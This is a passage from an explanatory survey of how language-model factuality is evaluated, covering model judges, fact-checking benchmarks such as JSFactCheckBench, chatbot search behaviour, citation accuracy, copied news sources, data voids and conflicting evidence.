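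The judges' verdicts depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. GPT-4o accepted between 18% and 98% of ungrounded responses, depending on which of seven prompts it received. With the most lenient prompt, its overall accuracy was 84%, slightly higher than with the prompt that Jacovi and colleagues chose. Most of the responses were grounded, so a judge that accepted nearly everything would usually be right. They therefore chose prompts by macro-F1, which gives grounded and ungrounded responses equal weight.

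A model can also pass the grounding test with a response that contains almost no information. When asked why a company's revenue fell, it might reply that the company "faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue". The three judges therefore also check whether each response addresses the request, and a response counts as inaccurate if all three find that it doesn't. This check lowered scores by 1% to 5% and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second. Because all three judges must agree, it disqualifies only the most evasive responses.

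### The FACTS Leaderboard

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) combines this test with three others. In one, the model must answer factual questions from memory. In another, it can search the web, and in the last, it answers questions about images. The overall score is the average of the four. The table shows selected scores from December 2025.

| Model | Overall | Document | Memory | Search | Images |
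|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 69.0 | 76.4 | 83.8 | 46.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.1 | 74.2 | 63.2 | 63.9 | 46.9 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 69.6 | 55.8 | 77.7 | 44.1 |
| Grok 4 | 53.6 | 54.7 | 58.6 | 75.3 | 25.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.3 | 62.1 | 30.6 | 73.2 | 39.2 |

Gemini 3 Pro led overall, but it was worse than its predecessor at keeping to a supplied document. A developer who needs a model to summarise contracts should therefore look at the document score, not the average.

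Newer models still made many errors as judges at the end of 2025. The document test now uses two of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, which Cheng and colleagues compared with human ratings of 320 responses. The precision and recall they report imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted about 51% of the ungrounded responses and GPT-5 about 32%. GPT-5 also rejected 27% of the grounded ones. Overall accuracy was 76% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 72% for GPT-5, while a judge that accepted every response would have scored 79% without catching any errors.

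Model judges do much better when they only have to compare a short answer with a known correct one, as in the memory and search tests. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), two open models relabelled 1,770 short answers and agreed with strict text matching on 96.6% and 95.9% of them. In most disagreements, the matching software had failed to read the answer because of its formatting. A judge's accuracy on short answers is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will check a long response.

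### Testing the checkers with JSFactCheckBench

The quality of the human labels used to test a fact-checker depends on the labeling rules. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada et al., 2026) presents JSFactCheckBench, a Japanese benchmark that sets out these rules explicitly. It contains 1,913 claims from 170 language model answers to 85 questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. One question is whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free.

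Evidence can come only from an allowlist of 1,397 web domains. These belong to public bodies, universities, companies and news organisations, or appear repeatedly as references on Japanese Wikipedia. Niwa and colleagues excluded two fact-checking sites so that a checker couldn't copy a verdict. They also excluded PDF files, which would have taken annotators too long to read, so some official reports are missing.

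Each label also has a reference time, because the answers to 46% of the questions can change. The claim is judged as of that date, normally the day the evidence was collected. A third rule separates main claims from supplementary ones by importance. For the ambulance question, "Calling an ambulance is generally free" is a main claim because it answers the question, while a remark about hospital charges is supplementary.

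Three professional annotators judged each claim, which took nine minutes of their combined time and cost about $7.50. That is at least 50 times what Min and colleagues paid per claim, mainly because each annotator could consult up to ten web pages, whereas most of Min and colleagues' biographies were checked by one annotator using Wikipedia. The three annotators found that 49% of the claims were supported, 13% were refuted, 29% lacked enough information to judge, and 9% couldn't be evaluated.

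The labels can be wrong. If one annotator finds supporting evidence and the other two find none, the claim counts as supported. This rule is sensible when the other two have missed a page, but it lets one person's misreading decide the label. Two more annotators relabelled 50 claims, and all three sets of labels agreed on 94% of them. But the new annotators saw the passage the first team had chosen, so the test couldn't reveal evidence the first team had missed.

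Niwa and colleagues then tested six models as checkers. The first two columns of scores in the table give macro-F1 over three verdicts (supported, refuted and not enough information), and the last two give accuracy when the model is given the relevant web page.

| Checker | Given the deciding passage | Given up to ten pages | Main claims | Supplementary claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Swallow | 0.691 | 0.458 | 56.3% | 68.7% |
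| Qwen3-Swallow | 0.695 | 0.622 | 69.7% | 75.4% |
| LLM-jp-4 | 0.752 | 0.624 | 71.0% | 74.6% |
| Mistral-Nemo-Ja | 0.724 | 0.581 | 64.8% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.770 | 0.700 | 70.7% | 74.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.753 | 0.705 | 67.0% | 77.0% |

All six fact-checkers were less accurate on main claims, which directly answer the question, than on supplementary claims, though the difference was statistically significant for only three. Supplementary claims outnumber main claims by about 2.5 to 1, so they largely determine overall accuracy. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest overall accuracy, at 74.6%, but was significantly less accurate than GPT-5.1 on main claims. A developer who chose a checker by overall accuracy could end up with one that misses more of the errors that matter most to users.

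The models performed similarly when they received the passage that settled the claim, but differed more when they had to find it among several pages, which is closer to how a real checker works. The four open models (8 to 12 billion parameters) also became much less accurate when they saw the question and the full answer alongside the claim. LLM-jp-4 then labeled 93% of claims as supported, up from 54%, even though it was instructed not to treat the answer as evidence. The surrounding text seems to have affected its judgments. A second benefit of extracting self-contained claims is therefore that the checker can judge each one without seeing the answer it came from.

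### How small errors accumulate

The answers in JSFactCheckBench contain about 11 claims on average. If a checker is right about each claim 95% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that all 11 verdicts are right is

0.95¹¹ ≈ 0.57

so 43% of answers receive at least one wrong verdict. At Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy of 74.6%, all 11 verdicts would be right only about 4% of the time. Errors that cluster in a few difficult answers do less damage. At 95% accuracy, up to 95% of answers could then have no wrong verdicts.

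Whether a checker's errors matter depends on how a developer uses its verdicts. Suppose 80% of a model's claims are supported, and the checker misjudges 5% of supported and 5% of unsupported claims. The measured rate is 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20, or 77%. That is only three points too low, which is accurate enough to compare models that differ widely. But if the developer uses the same checker to block any answer with an unsupported claim, it will wrongly block 43% of the 11-claim answers that contain no errors. It would be better to have the checker mark doubtful sentences for the user to check.

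### The human work that remains

People still have to decide which sources count, as of what date, and which claims matter most. A language model could propose these rules, but the developer needs to settle them before comparing verdicts. Otherwise, a checker may appear wrong when it has only followed a different rule.

People also have to label enough bad responses to show what the checker misses. To estimate how often it accepts false claims to within about five percentage points, a developer needs roughly 380 of them. In JSFactCheckBench, 13% of claims are refuted. At that rate, the developer would have to label about 2,900 claims, which would cost about $22,000. It would be cheaper to look for false claims deliberately, for example by having people label more of the claims on which two checkers disagree, but the developer would still need a random sample to estimate the error rate in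 normal use.

Some claims also need discussion. Fixed rules for combining the three annotators' answers settled 98% of JSFactCheckBench's factuality labels and 97% of its importance labels, and two more annotators discussed the rest. Developers need new labels when the judge, its prompt, or the facts change. The annotators must also work without a chatbot, so that their labels remain an independent test of the judge.

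## When today's chatbots search and whether their citations hold

LaMDA's crowdworkers decided which claims to look up, but today's chatbots decide for themselves. They can search needlessly, which adds time and expense without improving the answer, or fail to search and leave an error that a web page could have corrected. Even after a useful search, the citations in the answer may not support the claims beside them.

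### How often chatbots search

Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, traced web search by chatbots from the user's prompt to the citations in the answer. They recruited 613 people who requested their own chat histories under European data protection law and donated them for research. The histories contain 171,264 conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, along with records of the chatbots' searches and citations.

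People use these chatbots for different things, so the histories can't show how each one would handle the same request. Amani and colleagues therefore also sent 1,000 prompts to a model from each company through its API, the interface that software developers use. All four models came out between February and May 2026.

| Chatbot | Donated conversations | Turns with a search | Model in the controlled run | Prompts it searched for, of 1,000 |
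|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 143,730 | 6.1% | GPT-5.3-chat | 140 |
| Claude | 9,267 | 2.6% | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 |
| Grok | 9,005 | 5.6% | Grok-4.3 | 766 |
| DeepSeek | 9,262 | 4.8% | DeepSeek-v4-flash | 584 |

Of the four platforms, Claude searched least often in the donated conversations and most often in the controlled run. Its users may have asked more about programming, which seldom triggers a search on any platform. Questions about travel, shopping and the weather trigger searches far more often. Claude may also receive different instructions in the public app than through the API.

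The counts in the last column don't represent everyday use, because half of the 1,000 prompts had triggered a search when a user originally sent them to ChatGPT. GPT-5.3-chat ran a search for only 140 prompts, so it ran none for at least 360 of the 500 that had originally triggered one. In the donated conversations, by contrast, the share of turns with a search has risen over time on all four platforms.

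When chatbots do search, they often send more than one query. The median number of queries per prompt ranged from two for Claude to four for Grok. ChatGPT often sends several at once, while Claude sends one, reads the results and then decides whether to send another. Later queries tend to be more specific, adding a date, place or name.

### How much the instructions matter

Whether a chatbot searches depends partly on its system prompt, the hidden instructions that a company places before the conversation. Unofficial copies of the system prompts for three OpenAI models circulate online. Amani and colleagues took the rules about searching from each copy, gave them to the other models and ran the same 1,000 prompts. The table shows how many prompts led to a search.

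| Model | With GPT-5.3-chat's rules | With GPT-4.1-mini's rules | With o4-mini's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 145 | 169 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 407 | 417 | 440 |
| o4-mini | 478 | 640 | 634 |

o4-mini's rules include the line "Err on the side of over-browsing", while GPT-5.3-chat's list requests that need no search, such as greetings and translations of text the user has supplied. Switching o4-mini to GPT-5.3-chat's rules cut the number of prompts on which it searched from 634 to 478, but switching GPT-5.3-chat to o4-mini's rules raised its number only from 140 to 169. When both models had the same rules, o4-mini searched on at least 338 more prompts than GPT-5.3-chat did, so most of the difference comes from the models themselves, presumably from how their developers trained them. Rewriting the instructions of a model that rarely searches may therefore not make it search much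 more.

### Whether the searches improved the answers

Amani and colleagues then switched search off and reran each model on the prompts for which it had searched. A model judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, scored the factual accuracy of every response from 1 (mostly incorrect) to 5 (fully correct).

| Model | Searched prompts, search on | Same prompts, search off | Prompts the model didn't search for |
|---|---|---|---|
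| GPT-5.3-chat | 3.50 | 2.81 | 3.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.29 | 3.41 | 4.36 |
| Grok-4.3 | 3.81 | 3.30 | 4.42 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 3.13 | 2.50 | 3.85 |

Search raised the score by 0.5 to 0.7 points for three of the models, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.12 points lower with search. Its answers were more complete with search (3.47 compared with 3.30), so they may have contained more claims that could be wrong. The judge might also have marked recent facts as errors if it had no search tool, because its prompt contained only the user's message and the response.

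The drop is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0038), but the judge is poorly suited to measuring such a small difference. Three of the paper's authors scored 30 examples, and their agreement on factual accuracy was barely better than chance (weighted kappa of 0.005), although kappa can understate agreement when most scores are alike. The judge came within one point of their median score 67% of the time. If the median were 4, random scores would do so 60% of the time. Random errors mostly average out over hundreds of prompts, so the larger gains are more credible than Claude's small loss. A consistent bias, such as one toward answers with citations, would not average out.

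Searching more often didn't guarantee more accurate answers. When each group of prompts is weighted by its size, GPT-5.3-chat averaged 3.90 over all 1,000 prompts and Grok-4.3 averaged 3.95, although Grok searched more than five times as often. Claude searched most and averaged 3.48.

All four models scored highest on the prompts they answered without searching. Amani and colleagues conclude that models are good at judging when they don't need to search, but those prompts may have been easier. A request to explain a grammar rule will usually get a more accurate answer than a question about this week's train strikes, whether or not the model searches. Claude's high score of 4.36 fits this explanation, because Claude answered only 175 prompts without searching, and those were probably the easiest.

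This experiment could not detect missed searches because it had no condition that made the model search on the prompts it had skipped. Suppose a model scores 4.0 on those prompts but would have scored 4.4 if it had searched. Not searching was then a mistake on average, even if the model scored only 3.5 on the prompts where it did search.

### Answering every question with and without search

Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, made that comparison. They had seven models answer each question once without search, once with a compulsory search and once with a free choice. They say that a model needs a search if its score without one falls below an acceptable level, and they define the usefulness of a search as

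utility = score with search − score without search

A search is needless if its utility is zero or negative. A missed search is one the model didn't make but that would have had positive utility.

In one task, the models described 500 entities taken from real chat logs, and a model judge checked the claims in each description. The table shows how requiring a search changed the scores of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Wu and colleagues sorted the scores into low, middle and high bands and counted the descriptions that changed band.

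| Score without search | Descriptions | Better with search | Same band | Worse with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low or middle | 350 | 154 | 188 | 8 |
| High | 150 | – | 102 | 48 |

Search improved 44% of the descriptions that needed it and harmed 32% of those that didn't. Some of each change may come from random variation in the answers or the scoring, which can only move a description down from the high band or up from the low one.

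The next table gives average scores, from 0 to 1, for four of the models on the same task. The last column shows the score each model would get if it searched only when searching improved its score. Percentages in brackets show how often the model searched.

| Model | Never search | Always search | Model's own choice | Best choice in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
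| Mistral 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |

Llama searched every time, and about 43% of its searches were unnecessary. Mistral never searched, so it missed a useful search on about half of the descriptions. GPT-OSS-120B chose when to search but would have scored higher by always searching, so missed searches lowered its accuracy more than unnecessary ones did. GPT-5.5 searched about a third of the time but gained nothing on average, apparently because it often searched for the wrong entities.

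The hindsight scores overstate what better decisions could achieve because they take the better of two attempts at every description, which is partly luck. If a model were equally likely to score 0.80 or 0.90, with or without search, its average would be 0.85, but the better of two attempts would average 0.875. This matters most for GPT-5.5, which Wu and colleagues ran at a setting that makes its answers vary. They also checked their judge against people on only 100 examples, most of which had the same verdict.

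The models' own statements about whether they needed to search were unreliable, so Wu and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict this from a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing the question. When the classifier decided whether to search, GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.76, as high as when it always searched, with 28% fewer searches. Predicting whether a search would help was harder, because that also depends on what the search engine returns.

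### Questions that no search can answer

Some searches are needless because the answer doesn't exist. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) defines over-searching as continuing to search after reaching the correct outcome. Because a model can switch between right and wrong answers as it reads more pages, the researchers look for over-searching across a whole set of questions. It occurs when extra searches add to the cost but no longer add correct responses.

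Their benchmark contains 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some of these are about the future ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"), some rest on a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?"), and others leave out a necessary detail ("What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state). The correct response to an unanswerable question is to decline, express uncertainty or ask what the user means.

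Across nine models, search raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% but lowered the share of unanswerable questions handled correctly from 54.7% to 47.7%. Unanswerable questions are probably less common in real use than in this benchmark. By these averages, search increases the total number of correct responses as long as fewer than about two-thirds of the questions are unanswerable.

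Xie and colleagues also measure the cost of each correct response:

cost per correct response = total cost ÷ number of correct responses

cost of one response = tokens written + 0.25 × tokens read + 500 × searches

Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model processes. A 200-token response that took two searches and 2,000 tokens of reading has a weighted token total of 1,700, with 200 for the response, 500 for the searches and 1,000 for the reading. With search, the average total per correct response doubled from 382 to 765. When Xie and colleagues let o4-mini search more times per question, its accuracy on answerable questions rose sharply with the first search and levelled off after about seven. Its handling of unanswerable questions got steadily worse, and the token total kept rising up to the limit of 19 searches.

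One likely reason is that, as with GopherCite and Red Bull, people seldom publish pages that rule an answer out. Models responded correctly to unanswerable questions only 16% to 20% of the time when all the relevant documents in the search results seemed to supply an answer, compared with 89% to 99% when all of them indicated that there was no answer. The questions in the second group may also be more obviously unanswerable, so the documents might not explain the whole difference. When ten artificial documents indicating that there was no answer were added for every question, the rate of correct responses rose by only 3.6 percentage points, possibly because the search seldom ranked those documents highly.

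Earlier turns in a conversation also affect the decision, which a test made up of single questions would not detect. GPT-4o-mini was less likely to decline an unanswerable question after several answerable ones, but a run of unanswerable questions had no such effect.

When Xie and colleagues told six models that declining was a valid response, correct handling of unanswerable questions rose from 50.2% to 60.2% and the cost per correct response fell by about a quarter, but accuracy on answerable questions fell from 71.4% to 69.9%. The responses were judged by GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with human judgments 84% of the time, so the 1.5-point drop is less certain than the 10-point gain.

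### Citation recall and precision

A well-chosen search still leaves the user to work out which source supports which claim. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, introduced two measures of how well citations do this job:

citation recall = sentences that their citations fully support ÷ all sentences that need support

citation precision = citations that support their sentence ÷ all citations

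The table adapts their examples to an invented answer about cycling.

| Sentence | Its citations | Fully supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol. | Two pages, one for each benefit | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| It also improves sleep. | A page about bicycle repairs | No | 0 of 1 |
| Most doctors recommend it. | None | No | – |

Recall is 1/3 because one of the three sentences is fully supported, and precision is 2/3 because two of the three citations contribute to that support. The first two pages each support half of the sentence that cites them, but both count because together they support all of it. Neither would count if another citation supported the whole sentence alone. LaMDA's citation accuracy metric would count the whole answer as cited.

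The two measures penalize opposite faults. A system that attached every page on the web to every sentence would have high recall but very low precision, while one that cited a single sentence correctly and left the rest uncited would have perfect precision but low recall.

Liu and colleagues require a source even for common knowledge, such as "The Pope is Catholic". The main exceptions are questions to the user and the system's statements about itself.

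Thirty-four trained crowdworkers judged answers from Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat to 1,450 queries. Average citation recall was 51.5% and average citation precision was 74.5%, but the systems varied widely. YouChat's recall was only 11.1%, while Bing Chat's precision was 89.5%. The answers date from February and March 2023, so these scores are out of date.

The systems with the most precise citations received the lowest ratings for usefulness (a correlation of −0.96, though from only four systems). Bing Chat often copied closely from its sources, which makes a citation accurate even when the text doesn't answer the question. When the researchers asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat gave well-supported sentences about biological evolution.

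### Following today's claims to their sources

Amani and colleagues split current chatbots' answers into atomic claims and used a model judge to compare each claim with the pages the chatbot had cited or found. The judge first checked the citation immediately after the claim, then the answer's other citations, and finally the search results the answer didn't cite. The table gives the range across chatbots for both the donated conversations and the controlled run.

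| Where the judge found support | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| The citation immediately after the claim | 30–46% |
| A search result that the answer didn't cite | 14–53% |
| Nowhere | 15–20% or more |

A user who clicks the link beside a claim will find support for it less than half the time. Other citations in the same answer support many of the remaining claims, and search results that the user may never see support others.

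These shares don't show that citations have become worse since 2023. Liu and colleagues scored whole sentences and left out statements that needed no source, whereas Amani and colleagues' definition of a claim includes opinions and predictions, which a web page often can't support.

An uncited page may support a claim without being the chatbot's source for it. The chatbot may have learned the fact in training, and ChatGPT's searches returned about 43 results per prompt, so one of those pages may contain the same fact by coincidence. But Grok's answers in the donated conversations included only 0.7 links on average, out of about 41 results, so the judge couldn't have found a citation for many of its claims. Adding more links would at least let users check the answers.

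The claims without support were also less accurate. On the five-point scale, ChatGPT's claims averaged 3.47 when the adjacent citation supported them, 3.33 when only an uncited result did, and 2.84 when the judge found no support. This comparison favours claims with support, because GPT-4o-mini, which judged accuracy here, could search the web. A true claim that few pages mention would be hard for it to confirm, and would also be likely to fall in the unsupported group.

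The model that judged support agreed with the majority verdict of human checkers 93% of the time, but on only 30 examples, so the true rate could be roughly 78% to 98%. Amani and colleagues report no human check of GPT-4o-mini's accuracy scores for single claims. They also used a different judge model for each company's conversations, to avoid passing private data between companies. Differences between the chatbots' scores may therefore be partly due to differences between the judges.

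### Invented links

Chatbots rarely invent links now. Amani and colleagues counted a link as hallucinated if the website returned a "page not found" error and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy. In the donated conversations, 1.9% of ChatGPT's links were hallucinated, as were 1.7% of DeepSeek's, 1.2% of Claude's and 0.3% of Grok's. In the controlled run, the rate was 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and about 0.2% or less for GPT-5.3-chat and Grok-4.3.

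Even these rates are probably too high. Of the 3,277 ChatGPT links classified as hallucinated, 3,190 had appeared in its search results. A chatbot is unlikely to have invented a link that its search engine returned, so most were probably real pages that disappeared before the archive saved them. The remaining 87 make up about 0.05% of all the links ChatGPT cited. The method could miss some invented links, because one that redirects to a website's home page would pass as valid. Still, a user is far more likely to be given a real page that doesn't support the claim than a link to a page that never existed.

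### Citations to videos

Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2026), in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, examined citations to videos, which take users much longer to check. They put 2,109 questions about medicine, economics and general knowledge to Gemini 2.5 Pro and instructed it to support its claims with YouTube videos. They kept the claims that cited a single video, leaving 11,943 claim-video pairs. Three model judges then compared each claim with the video's title, description and automatic transcript.

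| Judge | Unsupported claims, by subject | Most common fault |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.8–6.0% | Details that the video's text doesn't contain |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 3.7–6.5% | Details that the video's text doesn't contain |
| GPT-5.2 | 12.2–18.7% | Overstatement |

Citation precision was between 81% and 96%, depending on the judge and the subject, with exactly one citation for each claim in the sample. This looks better than results for text. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello cite an audit of deep research agents, which write long reports from many searches, where citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80%. But in their own audit, they told Gemini to make claims that videos supported, which ordinary users seldom do. Their audit also can't measure recall, because the sample excluded claims without a citation.

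The share of claims found to lack support in the same answers ranged from one in 20 to one in six, depending on the judge. GPT-5.2 classified more than 60% of the failures it found as overstatements, which are partly a matter of opinion. One human annotator accepted 12 claims that GPT-5.2 had rejected. Across two samples of about 100 claims each, the judges agreed with the annotators between 80% and 95% of the time.

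Some claims may also have had support on screen that the transcript didn't capture. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello had Gemini 3 Flash check about 1,000 claims, half of which had failed the text check, against the video itself. The supported share rose from 50% to 62.6%, so the text-only error rates are probably somewhat too high, though most of the claims that had failed still lacked support.

Outright contradictions were a minority of the failures for all three judges. More often, Gemini added a detail that wasn't in the video, such as an exact percentage or a date, which can make a claim sound better researched. A user can search a web page for such a detail in seconds but may have to watch an hour of video to find that it isn't there. A link to the moment in the video where the claim appears would remove most of that work.

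## When sources are wrong, missing or out of date

A rater can search carefully and still reach the wrong verdict. The table gives an example of each of four common causes. The bridge and the supplement are fictional.

| Cause | Claim | What the rater sees | What the rater misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor pages dominate the results | The US faces an "engineered famine" | Several sites that use the phrase | Reliable sites write about famine without the word "engineered" |
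| Several pages copy one origin | The Tarn Bridge will close in May | Three newspapers that agree | All three reprinted a press release that gave the wrong month |
| Nothing reliable exists | Ulvexa is safe for children | A confident page about Ulvexa | The seller wrote it, and nobody else has tested the product |
| The fact has changed | Both of Britain's female prime ministers have been Conservatives | An article from 2019 that confirms it | Liz Truss became the third in 2022 |

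### Searching for false news

Many media literacy guides advise readers to look up a story they doubt. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, tested this advice in five experiments with people in the United States. They picked popular articles from mainstream and low-quality news sites, usually within two or three days of publication. Participants rated each article's central claim as true, false or misleading, or impossible to determine. Professional fact-checkers judged the same articles, and their most common verdict counted as correct.

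In two experiments, one group searched before judging an article and another was not told to search. In the other three, the same people judged an article before and after searching. The table shows how much searching raised the share of people who called an article true, in percentage points.

| Experiment | Comparison | False articles | True articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. New articles | Two groups | +5.7 | +7.2 |
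| 2. New articles | Before and after | +7.1 | +2.1 (could be chance) |
| 3. The same articles, months later | Before and after | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4. Articles about COVID-19 | Before and after | +6.7 | +3.0 (could be chance) |
| 5. New articles, workers on Mechanical Turk | Two groups | +10.7 | +15 |

In the first four experiments, searching raised belief in the false articles by about a fifth. In the second experiment, 17.6% of those who had already correctly called an article false switched to "true" after searching, while 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true switched to "false".

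Searching made people more accepting of true and false articles alike, so its effect on a rater's overall accuracy depends on the mix of claims. If a share g of the claims is true, then

change in accuracy = g × (rise for true claims) − (1 − g) × (rise for false claims)

Searching improves overall accuracy when more than 42% of the claims are true, based on the figures from the fifth experiment, or more than 77%, based on those from the second. Raters who search could therefore judge a model's claims more accurately overall if most of the claims are true, even though they would accept more of the false ones.

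In the fifth experiment, a browser extension recorded what people typed and what Google returned. About 9% of the queries were the article's headline or web address. Of those queries, 77% returned at least one unreliable news site in the top ten results, compared with 21% of the others. With the original article excluded from the results, the figures were 57% and 18%. The "engineered famine" in the table comes from one of these headlines. Of the searches for "engineered famine", 63% returned an unreliable site, while none of the queries that mentioned famine without "engineered" did. A rater who pastes a model's claim into a search box could also get unreliable sites.

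Belief in false articles rose among people whose search results included at least 10% unreliable news sites, but not measurably among those who saw only very reliable ones. People chose their own queries, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and this comparison can't prove that poor results caused the increase.

Being paid evidently doesn't protect raters, since the Mechanical Turk workers showed the largest effect. Aslett and colleagues suspect the effect was largest in this group because the researchers could verify that these workers had searched. The effect on LaMDA's raters was probably smaller, because they mostly checked settled facts on topics from Wikipedia, for which reliable pages are plentiful. For questions about last week's news, I would expect an effect closer to the one in the experiment.

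The size of the effect is also less certain than the table suggests. The fact-checkers often disagreed (Fleiss' kappa of 0.42). Aslett and colleagues repeated the analysis using only articles whose verdict would stay the same if one fact-checker changed their mind. Searching still increased belief in false articles, but in two of four studies the increase was no longer statistically significant. *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* reports the opposite effect. After 104 participants searched online, their average credibility rating for the content of misleading videos fell from 2.2 to 1.9.

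Misinformation also seems to be rare in the search results for ordinary questions. In *DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), annotators read the results for 458 questions and found conflicts caused by misinformation for only 5. They were looking for disagreement between pages, though, so they could have missed a falsehood that every page repeated.

### Several pages with one origin

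Journalists who ask for two sources mean independent ones, so ten newspapers that print the same agency story count as one source. A rater who sees ten links may not notice that they all repeat one story. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and matched 18.9% of them to a near-copy from another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because many copies would have been outside their sample. In a labelled sample of matches, the most common reasons were that both outlets had printed the same agency story or had the same owner.

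They then tested whether model judges treat copies as confirmation. The judges read reports of 80 false claims about invented people, so they could not rely on prior knowledge. The table shows the share of these claims that each judge accepted as true.

| Judge | One report | Three identical reports | Three identical reports, with a note that they share one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 6% | 71% | 74% |
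| phi4 (14 billion parameters) | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The two small models treated reprints as confirmation and largely ignored the note. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted almost any claim after one report, so reprints could hardly make its judgments worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro applied the note too strictly, rejecting true claims that came with it as well as false ones, although it had accepted many claims after a single report. All four models are now old, so a developer would need to repeat the test on a current judge.

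Many true claims have only one source, so requiring two independent sources to guard against errors also excludes true claims. In a simulation by Metales and colleagues, this rule accepted only 50% of true claims when half of them had a single source, and 22% when 80% did. The rule also accepted 57% of the false claims that came with ten copies. Their software recognised each copy 92% of the time, and a single missed copy counts as a second source, so the probability of accepting such a claim is 1 − 0.92¹⁰.

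Grouping the copies and showing the judge one report from each group worked better. This reduced the share of copied falsehoods that the judges accepted by 10 to 24 percentage points, and the share of true claims they accepted by at most 4.2 points on average. Reworded copies are harder to group. The software compares wording, and it missed every article that a language model had rewritten. A second method, which checks whether an article adds new names and figures, caught 81% to 91% of those rewrites. But it recognised only 17% of the pairs in which journalists had worked from the same source, because journalists usually add their own details.

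### Data voids

Some topics have no reliable pages to copy. Golebiewski and boyd (2018), in *Data Voids*, use the term "data void" for search terms on which the available information is limited, non-existent or deeply problematic. Typical cases are obscure product names and news events in their first hours. For these terms, whoever publishes first may supply most of the search results.

A list of search results at least shows the user that the only sources are a shop and a forum, but a chatbot turns them into a fluent answer. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) invented the Ulvexa example in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, which tested three chatbots on topics with little reliable coverage. Content the researchers had planted appeared in 31% of 504 answers. Only 26.8% of the answers that cited or used it included a warning, so about 22% of all answers passed it on without one.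 Asking in a sceptical tone made no large difference. The questions contained the unusual terms in the planted content, so these figures don't apply to everyday questions.

Data voids can also explain some errors that look like the result of a disinformation campaign. Chatbots occasionally refer to disinformation sites linked to the Kremlin, and some researchers have blamed Russian actors for flooding the web with material meant for chatbots. In a small analysis, Alyukov (*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, 2025) found little evidence of this and argues that such references can reflect a lack of credible information.

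For a claim in a data void, the right verdict is that there isn't enough evidence. A chatbot could tell the user that it found only one page about Ulvexa and that the seller wrote it. The user wouldn't get an answer, but would learn why.

### Contested claims

Sometimes reliable sources exist but disagree. *ConflictScore* (2026) cites research in which 25% of open-domain questions brought up contradictory evidence, even though the questions were unambiguous. LaMDA's raters had to compare claims with the "general consensus according to Search", which could mean agreement among most pages, most experts or most people. Copies inflate the count of pages that agree. Agreement among experts is better evidence, but it is harder for a crowdworker to establish. Most people also agree on some misconceptions.

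Cattan and colleagues argue that the right response depends on why the sources differ:

- **Outdated pages:** for the number of countries that recognise same-sex marriage, pages gave 35, 37 and 38. The response should give the latest figure.
- **A mistake:** if one page gives the wrong release date for a television series, the response should ignore it.
- **Different meanings:** King Fahd International Airport in Saudi Arabia is the largest by area, while Atlanta's has the most passengers. A response about the "biggest" airport should give both.
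- **A real dispute:** sources disagree about whether fasting benefits people with diabetes. The response should say who holds which view.

A response should attribute conflicting claims to their sources only when there is a real dispute. If one source simply has a release date wrong, attributing each date to its source makes the error look like a debate. Attribution also changes what a rater has to check. To verify "fasting benefits people with diabetes", a rater needs evidence about fasting, but to verify "some small studies found benefits", they need only evidence that the studies exist. A model could pass this check by putting "some people say" in front of any falsehood, so a rater should also check whether the response fairly conveys how much support each view has.

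Groundedness scores barely reflect these faults. Gemini 2.5 Flash, in its reasoning mode, scored 96.2% for factual grounding on Cattan and colleagues' questions but handled real disputes properly only 36.2% of the time. It often gave one side, or gave both and strongly favoured one. When it had to identify the type of conflict before answering, the figure rose to 73.3%. A model judge produced these scores, and it agreed with human judgements on 89 of 100 examples.

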